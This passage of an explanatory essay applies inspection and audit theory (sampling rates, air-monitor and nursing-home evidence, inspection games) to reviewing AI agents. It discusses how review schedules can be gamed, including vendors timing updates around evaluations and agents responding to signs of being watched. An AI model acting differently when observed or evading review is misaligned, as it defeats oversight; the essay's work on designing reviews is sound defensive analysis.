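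In public transit, the rule has both lowered and raised the testing rate. The Federal Transit Administration halved the drug testing rate to 25% in 2007, then restored it to 50% for 2019 because the positive rate had exceeded 1% in 2017, according to its *Prevention of Alcohol Misuse and Prohibited Drug Use in Transit Operations* (2026). Trucking's rate also rose from 25% to 50% in 2020, according to CDLLife's *USDOT announces random drug and alcohol test rates for truckers in 2026* (2026).

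The higher testing rate in transit took effect a year after the year with the bad result ended. A new model version can change an agent overnight, so a firm that copied this timetable would react far too slowly. A firm could also fall below the 1% threshold by chance. If the true fault rate were 1.24%, the transit industry's positive rate in 2024, a firm making 300 checks per period would measure less than 1% about 28% of the time. Requiring two periods in a row below 1% would cut that to about 8%.

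One bad period is enough to raise the checking rate, so some increases will be unnecessary. If the true fault rate is 0.5%, 300 checks will show a rate of 1% or more about 19% of the time. Those unnecessary increases seem acceptable when a missed fault would do more harm than extra checking.

It is less clear whether more testing lowers the positive rate. Transit has tested at 50% since 2019, yet its positive rate was 1.23% in 2023 and 1.24% in 2024. The rate might have been higher with fewer tests, since workers who expect random tests have a reason to avoid drugs, but we can't tell from these figures.

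### Sampling tasks instead of actions

An agent's actions within a task are much more closely connected than different drivers' drug test results, because one misunderstanding at the start can make dozens of later actions wrong. An auditor who reads 300 actions from three tasks therefore learns much less about the agent than one who reads 300 unconnected actions.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, r, which is 0 when actions in the same task are no more alike than any others and 1 when they are all alike. If the auditor reads m actions from each task, n actions are worth about

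n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent checks. With 100 actions per task and r = 0.1, the 300 actions are worth about 28. With r = 1, they are worth three.

Tasks can resemble each other too. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good AI systems on 400 coding tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. When they treated all 400 tasks as independent, they wrongly declared one system better than another in 18.8% of trials. Treating each project as a unit reduced this to 3.5%.

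If a firm runs 50 agents on one model, a fault in one is probably present in all 50. A shared fault is easier to find because the auditor can come across it in any of the agents, and finding one should lead to more checks on every agent that uses the model. Clean reviews of all 50 agents are weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be, because the same rare situation could make them all fail at once.

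When an agent moves to a new model version, reviewers largely have to gather evidence again. Ameur and colleagues' method for repeated looks is valid only while the agent stays the same, and 299 clean checks of last month's version do not support the same guarantee for this month's. Old logs may also contain few examples of the situations a new version will face. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes filling these gaps with a limited number of test runs, chosen to cover situations that the agent will often face but the logs rarely contain.

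Some faults appear only over a sequence of actions, like the password file and the later outside post. An auditor who reviews isolated actions will catch almost none of these, even with a larger sample, so the auditor has to read whole tasks.

Reviewing whole tasks is much worse than checking scattered actions for catching faults that are visible in a single action. Suppose the example firm's 10,000 actions come from 100 tasks of 100 actions each, and every action in one task is bad. If the auditor can recognise each bad action on its own, 300 actions scattered across the month have a 95% chance of including at least one. Three whole tasks take just as long to read and have only a 3% chance of including the bad one. But an automatic screen already checks for faults visible in a single action, so human time is probably better spent on faults that can be seen only by reading a whole task.

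A simple way to choose tasks for review is to pick an action at random and read the whole task it belongs to. A task with 500 actions is then ten times as likely to be picked as one with 50, so people review more of the long tasks that AI judges seem to grade badly. To estimate the share of tasks with a fault, the auditor weights each reviewed task by the inverse of its number of actions.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes sampling an even larger unit. Independent auditors would select a whole contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, which may include hundreds of agent runs. The people responsible would then have to explain it without help from AI. If nobody understood it well enough, work on it would stop until somebody did. If a quarter of contributions would fail, the sampling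 formula gives 17 randomly chosen audits a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Comprehension audits are only a proposal. They test people's understanding rather than the agent's conduct, but someone who cannot explain a piece of work is unlikely to notice what is wrong with it.

The example firm could apply Dodge's plan to tasks. It would read every task until 20 in a row were good, then read a random 20%, and return to reading every task after a serious fault or a new model version. If 1% of tasks contained a fault, it would read about 23 of its 100 tasks a month. At 5%, it would read about 41, which would take 11 hours. If an update made one task in five faulty, it would read nearly all of them, which would take about 27 hours. A small firm may not have that much time and would do better to restrict the agent's permissions until the fault is fixed.

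## Air monitors, nursing homes and the cost of predictable inspections

The sampling formulas assume that the fault rate is the same whether or not an auditor is checking. If the people responsible know when a check is due, they may behave better that day, and the sample is then weak evidence about the rest of the month. This change in behavior is usually hard to measure because nobody records what happens between inspections, but air pollution and nursing homes are exceptions.

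### Air monitors on a published calendar

Under the US Clean Air Act, every county must meet federal limits on particulate pollution, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air. Counties that fail face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that staff must fetch and analyse, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites run only one day in six. By the EPA's 1993 estimates, a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it ran daily. The EPA publishes each year's monitoring dates before the year begins.

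Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days. Air near 1,193 monitoring sites held 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution did not differ significantly among the unmonitored days.

Inspectors often choose when to inspect, so a difference between inspected and uninspected days may reflect whatever prompted the visit, such as a leak. The EPA's calendar avoids this problem because it schedules monitoring every six days regardless of air quality. A monitor therefore runs on each day of the week once every 42 days. Weather, traffic and factory shifts have no six-day cycle, so if pollution has one, the calendar is the most likely cause.

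Zou also looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one. There was none at sites that ran every day, or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% before closure and disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have run and barely changed on the others, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days. These tests make it very hard to believe that the gap was a coincidence.

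The average gap is small partly because most counties were at little risk of exceeding the annual limit. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings for the previous month were above that limit, and there was no detectable gap when they were far below it.

It is less certain who was responsible. Zou suspected local governments, because the EPA judges counties rather than individual factories, and factories don't usually see last month's readings. Officials were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. But that increase accounted for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, and Zou did not observe any official asking a factory to cut production. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which have spare capacity and can probably move production between days more easily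 than a coal power station.

At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been zero. More frequent checks therefore seem to help a lot even when the dates are public, though Zou did find a response at one-day-in-three sites far from any daily monitor.

### Nursing homes that can guess the season

US states inspect nursing homes on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026) makes states responsible for keeping inspections unannounced and their timing unpredictable. Inspectors should vary the weekday and, if possible, avoid the month of the last inspection. At least 10% of inspections must begin on a weekend, before 6 a.m., or after 5 p.m. But CMS also requires states to inspect each home within 15 months of its last inspection and to keep the statewide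 average interval between inspections to 12 months or less, so managers can still make a good guess at the season of the next one.

*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74% of inspections came 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance that the next inspection was imminent stayed close to zero for about 35 weeks and then climbed steeply.

They measured each home's effort using daily payroll records for 2017 to 2019 and measures of care such as how many patients received antipsychotic drugs. Effort stayed somewhat raised for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors could return to check that the home had fixed its problems. It then fell to a low, flat level before rising again from about week 35. Patients were most likely to die midway between inspections, when effort was lowest, and a one-standard-deviation increase in effort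 was associated with 5.4% lower mortality.

Sicker patients arriving mid-cycle could have produced the same pattern. To check, Gandhi and colleagues predicted each patient's chance of survival from their health before admission, and found that it didn't detectably change over the cycle. They also checked whether homes were being tipped off. Staffing jumped on the day inspectors arrived but not in the days before, and homes did worse when an inspection came earlier than usual. Managers seem to have been responding to the rising chance of an inspection, without knowing the date.

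### What the nursing-home model adds

All of that comes from records of real homes. No state has tried fully unpredictable timing, so Gandhi and colleagues built a model to estimate what it would do. Each week, a simulated home weighs the cost of more effort against the benefit of doing well if inspectors come. Its result depends on a running record of effort:

record = 0.75 × this week's effort + 0.25 × last week's record

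With these weights, two good weeks make up about 94% of the record, so homes have an incentive to wait until an inspection is likely before adding staff. But sudden changes in staffing are expensive, so homes add staff gradually.

| Simulated schedule | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same frequency, equal chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |
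| Same frequency, exactly every 53 weeks | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |

Making inspections unpredictable raises the number of lives they save by 10% and reduces the information the regulator gets by 2.7%. Perfectly regular inspections save 12.9% fewer lives than the current ones and give the regulator less than 1% more information.

The gain arises because, in the real data, effort increased quickly as the chance of an inspection rose from zero and more slowly after that. A small chance of inspection every week therefore produces more total effort than a large chance in a few weeks. The size of the gain depends on the model. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) reported 12% from an earlier version.

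The 2.7% figure may understate how much information the regulator would lose by making inspections unpredictable. Information here means the share of the variation in homes' quality that the regulator can account for. In the model, 46.7 percentage points of that share come from lasting differences between homes, which the regulator is assumed to know already. Recent inspections add only 9.6 points under current timing and 8.1 under unpredictable timing, so the switch reduces their contribution by about 16%.

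It could be larger still for an AI agent. In the model, any departure from a home's usual quality shrinks by half within about 13 weeks, so an annual inspection is soon out of date however it is scheduled. An agent with the wrong permissions keeps them until somebody notices. For a fault like that, the daily draw at the example firm doubled the average detection delay.

Gandhi and colleagues also say that extra inspections are 50% more effective at saving lives when the timing is unpredictable, but the difference is much smaller in their own totals. A 25% increase in inspections saves 247 more lives a year with unpredictable timing and 226 with current timing.

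Fully unpredictable timing would also break the 15-month rule. If the chance of an inspection were one in 53 every week, about 29% of gaps would last longer than 65 weeks. A regulator could keep the rule by inspecting any home that reaches the limit, but those homes would then know roughly when to expect the inspection.

### Restaurants and hospitals

Los Angeles County provides some evidence from real surprise visits. Hotels and food courts there often contain several food businesses, and an inspector sometimes checks more than one on the same day. The others can prepare once the inspector arrives. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared 1,913 businesses' results on those days with their results when they were the only one inspected, and so had no warning. Inspectors found 7.75% more violations on the visits without warning, and 16.3% more of the most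 serious kind.

Some of that difference may come from the inspectors. Ibanez and Toffel found that inspectors cite fewer violations with each successive visit in a day, and Makofske had no record of the order in which inspectors visited the businesses in a building.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), a randomized trial in Denmark, seems to be evidence to the contrary. All 23 public hospitals in the trial expected a visit on a set date, but inspectors came to 12 of them about three months early. Hospitals fell short on 4.0% of checks at the unannounced visits and 3.5% at the announced ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

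This is weaker evidence against surprise visits than it first appears. The unannounced visits found about an eighth more failures, similar to the Los Angeles result, but the trial was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance. The hospitals also had little reason to prepare, because the results were not made public and could not affect their accreditation. Zou's evidence from counties far below the pollution limit suggests that people don't adapt to a check that has no consequences for them.

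### Random dates and undisclosed dates

Nursing-home inspections have undisclosed dates but fairly regular timing. An inspector could instead draw dates at random and then publish them. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulated both public and private draws. In the simulation, a firm sends an auditor 12 reports, each giving a figure such as an accuracy rate. The auditor checks some of them against the truth and flags any gap too large to be sampling error.

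When the firm overstated every figure by five percentage points, an auditor who checked every third report found the problem after 2.0 rounds. An auditor who checked four reports drawn at random found it after 1.3 rounds on average. This is not good evidence that random audits are faster, because the regular auditor happened to start with the third report. Starting with the first report would have taken no rounds, and starting with the second would have taken one.

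The results change completely if the firm knows the audit dates, because it can report honestly when the auditor will check and overstate the rest of the time. None of the five audit policies in the simulation caught a firm that did this, including the one with randomly drawn dates.

Escalating on suspicion failed too. Under that policy, the auditor checks the fifth and ninth reports and, if it finds a suspicious gap, checks every later report. The firm knows which two reports will be checked and is honest on both, so the extra checks never start. Dodge's plan would have the same weakness if someone learned which items the inspectors would sample.

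Burnat and Davidson then kept the random draw but hid the dates from the firm. The auditor caught the firm in all 30 runs, both when it overstated every time and when it guessed four dates and was honest only on those. This took an average of 1.3 rounds in the first case and 2.1 in the second. To escape, the firm would have to guess all four dates correctly, a one in 495 chance.

| | Dates known in advance | Dates kept private |
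|---|---|---|
| Regular timing | Air monitors: less pollution on monitored days | Nursing homes: more effort as an inspection becomes likely |
| Random timing | Simulated firm: never caught | Simulated firm: caught in every run |

The simulation uses synthetic data and has no payoffs, so it cannot show whether cheating would be worthwhile or how often real firms do it. The failure with known dates follows from the set-up, since a firm that is honest at every check gives the auditor nothing to find. The simulation is still useful for separating random dates from secret ones, which people tend to treat as the same thing, because drawing dates at random deters nobody if firms learn the dates in advance.

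Secret audit dates don't solve every problem either. In another test, the firm based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. At a reported figure of 50%, this widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 points to about 10, so a five-point overstatement fell within it. More frequent checks would not have helped, but requiring a minimum sample size exposed the problem at the first audit. An auditor who lets an agent's operator choose which logs to hand over has a similar problem, however the audits are timed.

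Zou doubts that random monitoring dates set at the start of a year would stay hidden from local polluters, since local governments seem to be involved in the response to monitoring schedules. Choosing dates at random on short notice would be safer, but filter monitors need staff on site and laboratory work afterwards.

A firm can more easily keep its reviews of an AI agent unpredictable. It can decide each morning whether to hold a review, so there is no schedule to leak. For anything the logs record, it can also wait until the month is over and then choose which days to read, so nobody can know in advance which days to behave well on. This doesn't work for air monitors, because a filter collects nothing on days it isn't running.

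This works only if the logs are complete and the people under review cannot edit them. The logs should also record changes to the agent's permissions, so that the developer who wants five days of overly broad permissions cannot hide this by narrowing them before the review. Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey did not log what their agents did, so they could not review their agents this way.

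### Who adapts when the subject is an AI agent

People in counties and nursing homes adapt because they know roughly when a check is coming and have something to lose. With an AI agent, the closest equivalent to these people is the operator, the firm or team that runs the agent. At the example firm, the developer who set up the agent may lose useful permissions after a bad review, so they have a reason to prepare for it even if the agent behaves the same every day.

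Operators can also adapt more easily than nursing homes. A home has to find and pay extra staff, so its effort rises over many weeks before an inspection. An operator can narrow an agent's permissions in a minute and widen them again after the review. The improvement before a predictable review could therefore be much briefer than in nursing homes, and a reviewer who arrived a day early might see none of it.

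Even short notice may be too much for reviews of AI agents. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* reports that Australia now requires short-notice accreditation visits for all its hospitals, and gives 48 hours as an example of short notice. A hospital may not be able to retrain a ward's staff in 48 hours, but an agent's settings can easily be changed in that time.

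The vendor that supplies the agent may adapt as well. If it knew when a large customer held its annual evaluation, it could delay a risky update until afterwards or give the evaluator's account extra attention. Zou compares the air-quality pattern to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less under test than in normal use. A customer can make this harder by testing through ordinary accounts without telling the vendor. Burnat and Davidson's simulated firm is probably the closest match to a vendor, because it controls the figures the auditor sees. But Burnat and Davidson don't estimate how common such behaviour is, and the studies of real inspections are not about AI.

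These findings apply only weakly to the agent itself. Counties and nursing homes can remember their last inspection and estimate when the next is due. An agent cannot do this if it starts each task with no memory of earlier reviews and cannot read the schedule, although it may still respond to signs that it is being watched. The firm should keep review dates out of any calendar, inbox or shared folder the agent can open, which is easy to overlook when the agent has access to most of the company's files.

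A firm can also use Zou's method to check whether its own reviews change behaviour, by comparing the days just before a review with all other days. Suppose the example firm reviews its agent monthly and its automatic screen raises 48 flags a month. If reviews had no effect, about 57 of the year's 576 flags should fall in the three days before a review. Chance alone could move that number by about 15 in either direction, so only a drop of a quarter or more would stand out. Permission changes would probably be clearer evidence. If a developer narrowed the agent's permissions eight times in a year, and seven of those were in the three days before a review, the pattern would be clear without a statistical test.

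## Nuclear safeguards and the theory of when inspections should be random

Nuclear inspectors deal with a party that can watch and count their visits and choose when to cheat. They also have far too few inspections to check every site all the time. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) traces the mathematical study of this problem, the theory of inspection games, to arms-control research during the Cold War. The mathematician Melvin Dresher published what was probably the first such game in 1962 and suggested using it to verify a ban on nuclear tests.

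Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish these games from quality control, where there is no adversary. A government hiding a weapons programme might wait for the inspector to leave before resuming work, and so might a developer hiding an agent's overly broad permissions. The inspector therefore needs a schedule that remains effective even after the other side has figured out how it works.

### Surprise visits and mailbox declarations

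The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. That averages only a little over two per site. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras, tamper-revealing seals and radiation monitors, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*.

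The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement aims to deter diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection". How early depends on how long the material takes to turn into a weapon. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the agency's critical times range from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low-enriched uranium. These times set a deadline for detection, much as a backup's expiry date limits how long an error can go unnoticed and still be reversed.

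Some inspections follow a regular timetable, and others are random and come at short notice. At plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, the operator files frequent declarations of its material in an electronic "mailbox" and cannot change them afterwards. Inspectors arrive with little warning and compare what they find with the declarations. The operator has to be accurate every day, because it makes each declaration before it knows whether inspectors will check it.

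Surprise inspections are useful only at sites that inspectors know about and can enter. Iran has to allow inspections at short notice, according to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025), yet the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three sites that Iran had never declared. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all its field inspections in Iran because of the war, and by June it had resumed them only at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026). A firm has similar gaps if a team runs unregistered agents, or if a supplier holds the logs and won't share them.

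### How often is enough to deter?

The simplest inspection game has one period. Suppose the example firm's developer can widen an agent's permissions against the rules. This gains the developer g if nobody finds out and costs the developer b if somebody does. Following the rules gains and costs nothing. If the firm checks with probability p and always recognises a violation, breaking the rules is worth

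(1 − p) × g − p × b

to the developer. This is zero or less when

p ≥ g / (g + b)

With g = 1 and b = 4, the firm has to check at least 20% of the time. A bigger penalty lowers this threshold, and a more tempting violation raises it. Avenhaus describes random ticket inspection on public transport as one practical use of such models. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, checking about 5% of journeys is enough to make fare-dodging unprofitable.

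Reviewers also miss things. If their catch rate is d, p × d replaces p, and the threshold becomes

p ≥ g / (d × (g + b))

A reviewer who recognises half of violations has to check 40% of the time to deter the developer. Below a catch rate of 20%, the required checking rate exceeds 100%, so no amount of checking is enough. Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, would be below that limit. Even if reviewers with that catch rate checked every time, the penalty would have to be more than six times the gain to deter the developer.

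False accusations make deterrence harder because they also punish people who follow the rules. If a reviewer with a 50% catch rate wrongly accuses 10% of the innocent people checked, and those people receive the full penalty, the inspection rate needed for deterrence rises from 40% to about 48%. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that false alarms hurt the inspector as well.

These thresholds apply to a single opportunity, while the developer in the example wants broad permissions for five days. The daily draw's one-in-30 chance of review adds up to about 16% over that time, which isn't quite enough. The firm would need to review on about one day in 23, or one in 11 if its reviewers recognise only half of violations.

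### Why the inspector has to commit

The firm can use a threshold to decide how often to check, but once it has deterred everyone, it has little reason to keep checking. If the developer expects the firm to stop, the violation becomes attractive again.

Suppose a check costs the firm 1, finding and repairing a violation costs another 2, and an undetected violation costs 10. If the firm decides afresh each time, neither side can settle on a predictable choice. The firm checks 20% of the time, which makes the developer indifferent between following and breaking the rules. The developer breaks them 12.5% of the time, which makes the firm indifferent between checking and not checking. The firm's average loss is 1.25.

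If the firm can commit to checking 20% of the time, or very slightly more, and the developer believes it, the developer follows the rules. The firm then loses only the cost of the checks, an average of 0.2, and does no more checking than before. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes this as leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it.

Keeping such a commitment is harder when the checks are random. If a firm promises a review on the first of every month and skips one, everybody notices. If it promises to decide by random draw each day whether to hold a review, some months will have none by chance, so a busy manager can quietly stop making the draws.

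*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models an inspector who cannot commit to carrying out inspections. In the model, random inspections would be cheaper if the inspector could be trusted to do them. Otherwise predictable inspections are best, because the other side can see at once when the inspector has become lax, and the inspector keeps working for fear of losing the other side's trust. This is a serious objection to random review in a small firm where the same person makes the random draw and does the reviews.

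Achim and Knoepfle suggest separating the people who plan inspections from those who carry them out, and keeping records that others can verify. The example firm could have a colleague make the daily draw and publish each month's results after the month ends. Developers could then confirm that the firm held every review it drew, without learning any date in advance.

### A violator who can count

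Dresher's game adds a treaty limit on the number of inspections. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use over two periods. The other side can violate once, and it sees whether the inspector has already used the inspection. The inspector loses 1 if a violation succeeds, gains 1 if the inspection catches it, and gets 0 if there is no violation.

These are the inspector's results, depending on what happens in the first period:

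| First period | No violation yet | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1 | +1 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 |

The top-left result is −1 because the inspector has no inspections left for the second period, so the other side can violate safely. The bottom-left result is 0 because the inspector is certain to inspect in the second period, so the other side doesn't violate.

If the inspector inspects first with probability p, the average result is −p when the other side waits, and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, when it violates immediately. The best choice of p makes these equal, so that neither plan is better for the violator:

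−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3

The inspector should therefore inspect in the first period one time in three, and the value of the game is −1/3. If the inspector always inspected in the same period, the violator would pick the other one and the inspector would lose 1. The inspector usually saves the inspection for the second period because an unused inspection still deters.

The violator's remaining advantage comes entirely from seeing the inspection. If the inspector could hide it and chose between the two periods with equal probability, they would catch a violation half the time, and the average result would be 0. Nuclear inspectors can't visit a plant without its operator noticing, but a firm can read an agent's logs without telling the developer.

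von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution for n periods and m inspections, by solving the shorter games first and working backwards. If the violator can violate once, gains 1 from succeeding and loses b when an inspection catches the violation, the value to the inspector is

−C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and

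s(n, m) = the sum, for i from 0 to m, of C(n, i) × b^(m − i)

The chance of inspecting in the first period is

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

After each period, the inspector reapplies the formula to the periods and inspections that remain. With n = 2, m = 1 and b = 1, the formula gives Dresher's answer.

In the example firm's case, the periods could be the 12 months of a year. With b = 4 and a perfect reviewer, the results are as follows:

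| Reviews allowed per year | Chance of a review in the first month | Developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 20% | 0.01 |

As the allowance grows, the chance of a review in the first month approaches the 20% from the one-period game, because a firm with plenty of reviews left doesn't need to save them.

The table also shows a weakness of fixed quotas. Three reviews a year leave the developer an expected gain of 0.22, while an independent 20% chance of review each month leaves no expected gain and requires only 2.4 reviews a year on average. Under the quota, the developer can wait for the third review and know that no more will come that year. With independent draws, the chance of review stays at 20% each month regardless of how many reviews have already taken place.

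Von Stengel shows that this weakness remains even if the inspector announces the inspection probabilities and commits to them. The other side then complies while inspections remain and violates once they run out. He suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number. That would make the workload unpredictable. With a 20% chance of a review each month, the example firm would have no reviews in about 7% of years and five or more in another 7%.

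Von Stengel's solution is easier to apply because the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on whether an earlier violation succeeded, which an inspector usually can't know. This holds when the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would gain from it. If one stolen customer database were worth a hundred times more than the others but carried the same penalty, the firm would need a different inspection schedule.

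### Too few checks to go around

A firm may not be able to reach the threshold for everyone. Suppose it has 100 developers, it takes a 20% chance of a check to deter each of them, and the firm can check only ten. Spreading the checks evenly gives each developer a 10% chance and deters nobody. If the firm instead announces that it will draw all ten from a group of 50, each person in that group faces a 20% chance, so the same number of checks deters half of the developers.

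*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) uses this logic to explain why police sometimes concentrate on an arbitrary group and announce it. Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders published the times and places of some speed checks in advance, and rotated them between roads fairly mechanically. The purpose was to let drivers know where the police would be so that they would slow down there, although announcing the checks seems to contradict the case for secrecy.

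The strategy works only if people cannot easily move their violations out of the group. Drivers who need a particular road can't avoid it, but a developer might run a prohibited task through a colleague's agent. An announced crackdown therefore suits activity that is hard to move, such as access to the live customer database.

Risk scores are another way to concentrate checks. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) cites New York City's search for illegally divided homes. Before the city began using data to choose cases, 13% of those checked had conditions bad enough for inspectors to order people out. Afterward, the share rose above 70%.

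That improvement shows the city chose its cases better, but not that it found a larger share of all dangerous buildings. Che and colleagues model an inspector who gets information only by inspecting. An inspector who stops checking whatever looks safe won't notice if it becomes dangerous. In the long run, using data in this short-sighted way does no better than ignoring it.

The best policy in the model includes some checks where the data gives little immediate reason to check. These exploratory checks gather information, and they also deter people because the inspector has its own reason to carry them out. But this advantage disappears if the people under inspection can see the same data. This gives the example firm another reason to run random audits alongside the automatic screen, and a reason not to show developers the risk scores that determine when it reviews their agents.

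### Information favours a timetable, incentives favour chance

Inspection games are mostly about catching or deterring violations. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020), the inspector also values information for its own sake.

In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. An inspection costs money and reveals the current quality to the public. The firm cares about its reputation, so it makes an effort only if an inspection is likely enough, and soon enough, to reveal the benefit. The inspector looks for the best schedule that keeps the firm working as hard as it can.

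When the main purpose of reviews is to gather information, regular reviews are best. Just after a review, the inspector knows the quality and would learn almost nothing from another. The inspector then grows less certain as the quality has time to change. Regular spacing leaves enough time between reviews for each to be informative, whereas with random timing there may be two reviews in one week and then none for months.

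When incentives are all that matter, a constant hazard rate, under which a review is equally likely at every moment, is best because the firm must always find effort worthwhile. Under a timetable, its incentive is weakest just after a review, when the next one is furthest away. The inspector must make the interval short enough to keep the firm working even then, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs for the rest of the interval. A constant hazard rate keeps the incentive just strong enough throughout.

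Random reviews can be considerably less frequent than scheduled ones and still keep a firm working. Suppose the incentive from a future review fades by about 10% for each month the firm has to wait, and the firm keeps working only if at least half of the full incentive remains. Scheduled reviews must then come every 6.9 months, while random reviews with a constant hazard rate need to come only every ten months on average. Some random reviews come very soon, and their stronger effect more than makes up for the weaker effect of late ones.

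When reviews serve both to gather information and to maintain incentives, Varas and colleagues find that the best schedule begins with a review-free "holiday" after each review. After the holiday, the inspector reviews some firms immediately and the rest at random times, with a constant hazard rate. The holiday avoids reviews that would reveal little. Uncertainty eventually levels off, so delaying a review further adds little to what it would reveal, and the inspector can concentrate on maintaining incentives at the lowest cost.

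With the same numbers as before, a firm with a three-month holiday would have to review about 35% of its cases when the holiday ends, then give the rest about a 10% chance of review each month. The average interval between reviews would be about 9.5 months. The immediate reviews are needed because the holiday weakens incentives, and a strong chance of review at the end restores them.

A period without reviews is safe only if neglect during it still shows at the end. That is plausible for an agent's test coverage, documentation and backups, which take time to improve. It isn't true of permissions that a developer can widen and narrow again in a minute. Varas and colleagues draw a similar distinction in education, where teachers often use surprise quizzes to test material that students could cram at short notice and scheduled exams to test deeper understanding.

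Their results fit the nursing-home simulations, in which unpredictable inspections saved more lives but gave the regulator slightly less information. They also explain why aviation authorities rely on scheduled maintenance checks. Airlines usually have strong reasons to avoid a crash, so the checks are mainly meant to find faults. In the United States, one common type of check takes place every 400 to 600 flight hours.

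### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The economists Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle reach a different conclusion about incentives. According to *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Ball and Knoepfle find that the best timing for inspections depends on whether effort mainly produces breakthroughs or mainly prevents breakdowns.

In Ball and Knoepfle's model, a worker secretly chooses between working and shirking on a project. Working can produce a breakthrough and shirking can cause a breakdown, and either event ends the project. An inspection reveals whether the worker has ever shirked, and if so, the worker loses the project. The inspector wants to keep the worker from shirking with as few inspections as possible.

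If the work is mainly meant to produce breakthroughs, as in a start-up, regular inspections are cheapest. If it is mainly meant to prevent breakdowns, as in managing a bank's risks, random inspections with a constant hazard rate are cheapest. The proof compares the project's chance of lasting until an inspection if the worker shirks with its chance if the worker doesn't.

In the breakdown case, suppose a shirker's project has a 40% chance of breaking down each month, and a diligent worker's project never does. If the inspection always comes after four months, only 13% of shirkers' projects last long enough for an inspector to catch them. If it comes after either one month or seven, with equal chances, the average wait is the same, but inspectors catch 31%. Shirkers who expect the project to collapse soon worry more about an inspection that might come next month than about one that is certain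 but distant.

With breakthroughs, a fixed inspection date is better instead. Suppose a diligent worker has a 40% chance of finishing each month, and a shirker never finishes. The shirker will still be there whenever the inspection comes, so both schedules deter shirking equally. But a diligent worker is inspected only if the project is still running, which happens 13% of the time under the fixed date and 31% under the random one, so the fixed date leads to fewer inspections.

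Ball and Knoepfle also consider inspections that can miss shirking because it doesn't always leave evidence. A worker who has just passed an inspection is likely to pass another one the next day, so the inspector has a new reason to space inspections out. Regular timing is still best for breakthroughs, and it is now best for preventing breakdowns too, unless effort reduces their risk by a lot. If it does, the best schedule has a period without inspections, some chance of an inspection as soon as that period ends, and a constant hazard rate after that. Varas and colleagues recommend the same pattern, but here the inspector places no value on information for its own sake.

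The two models differ most clearly for a project with no breakthroughs or breakdowns. Varas and colleagues still prefer random timing for incentives, while Ball and Knoepfle find that regular and random inspections work equally well if they are perfect. The results differ because an inspection in the first model reveals current quality, which a firm can improve again after a bad period, while an inspection in the second reveals whether the worker has ever shirked, which can't be undone. Ball and Knoepfle therefore attribute the advantage of random timing in the earlier model to the kind of inspection it assumes.

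Both seem right about different reviews. If the example firm checks only the agent's current permissions, the developer can fix them just before a known date, so the firm needs surprise reviews. If it reads a complete log of permission changes that nobody can edit, a monthly review on a fixed date covers the five days of broad permissions whenever they occurred. With g = 1 and b = 4, a reviewer who reads that log and recognises at least 20% of such violations is enough to deter the developer, even though the date is public. A firm worried about this kind of behaviour would probably gain more from better logs than from a cleverer schedule.

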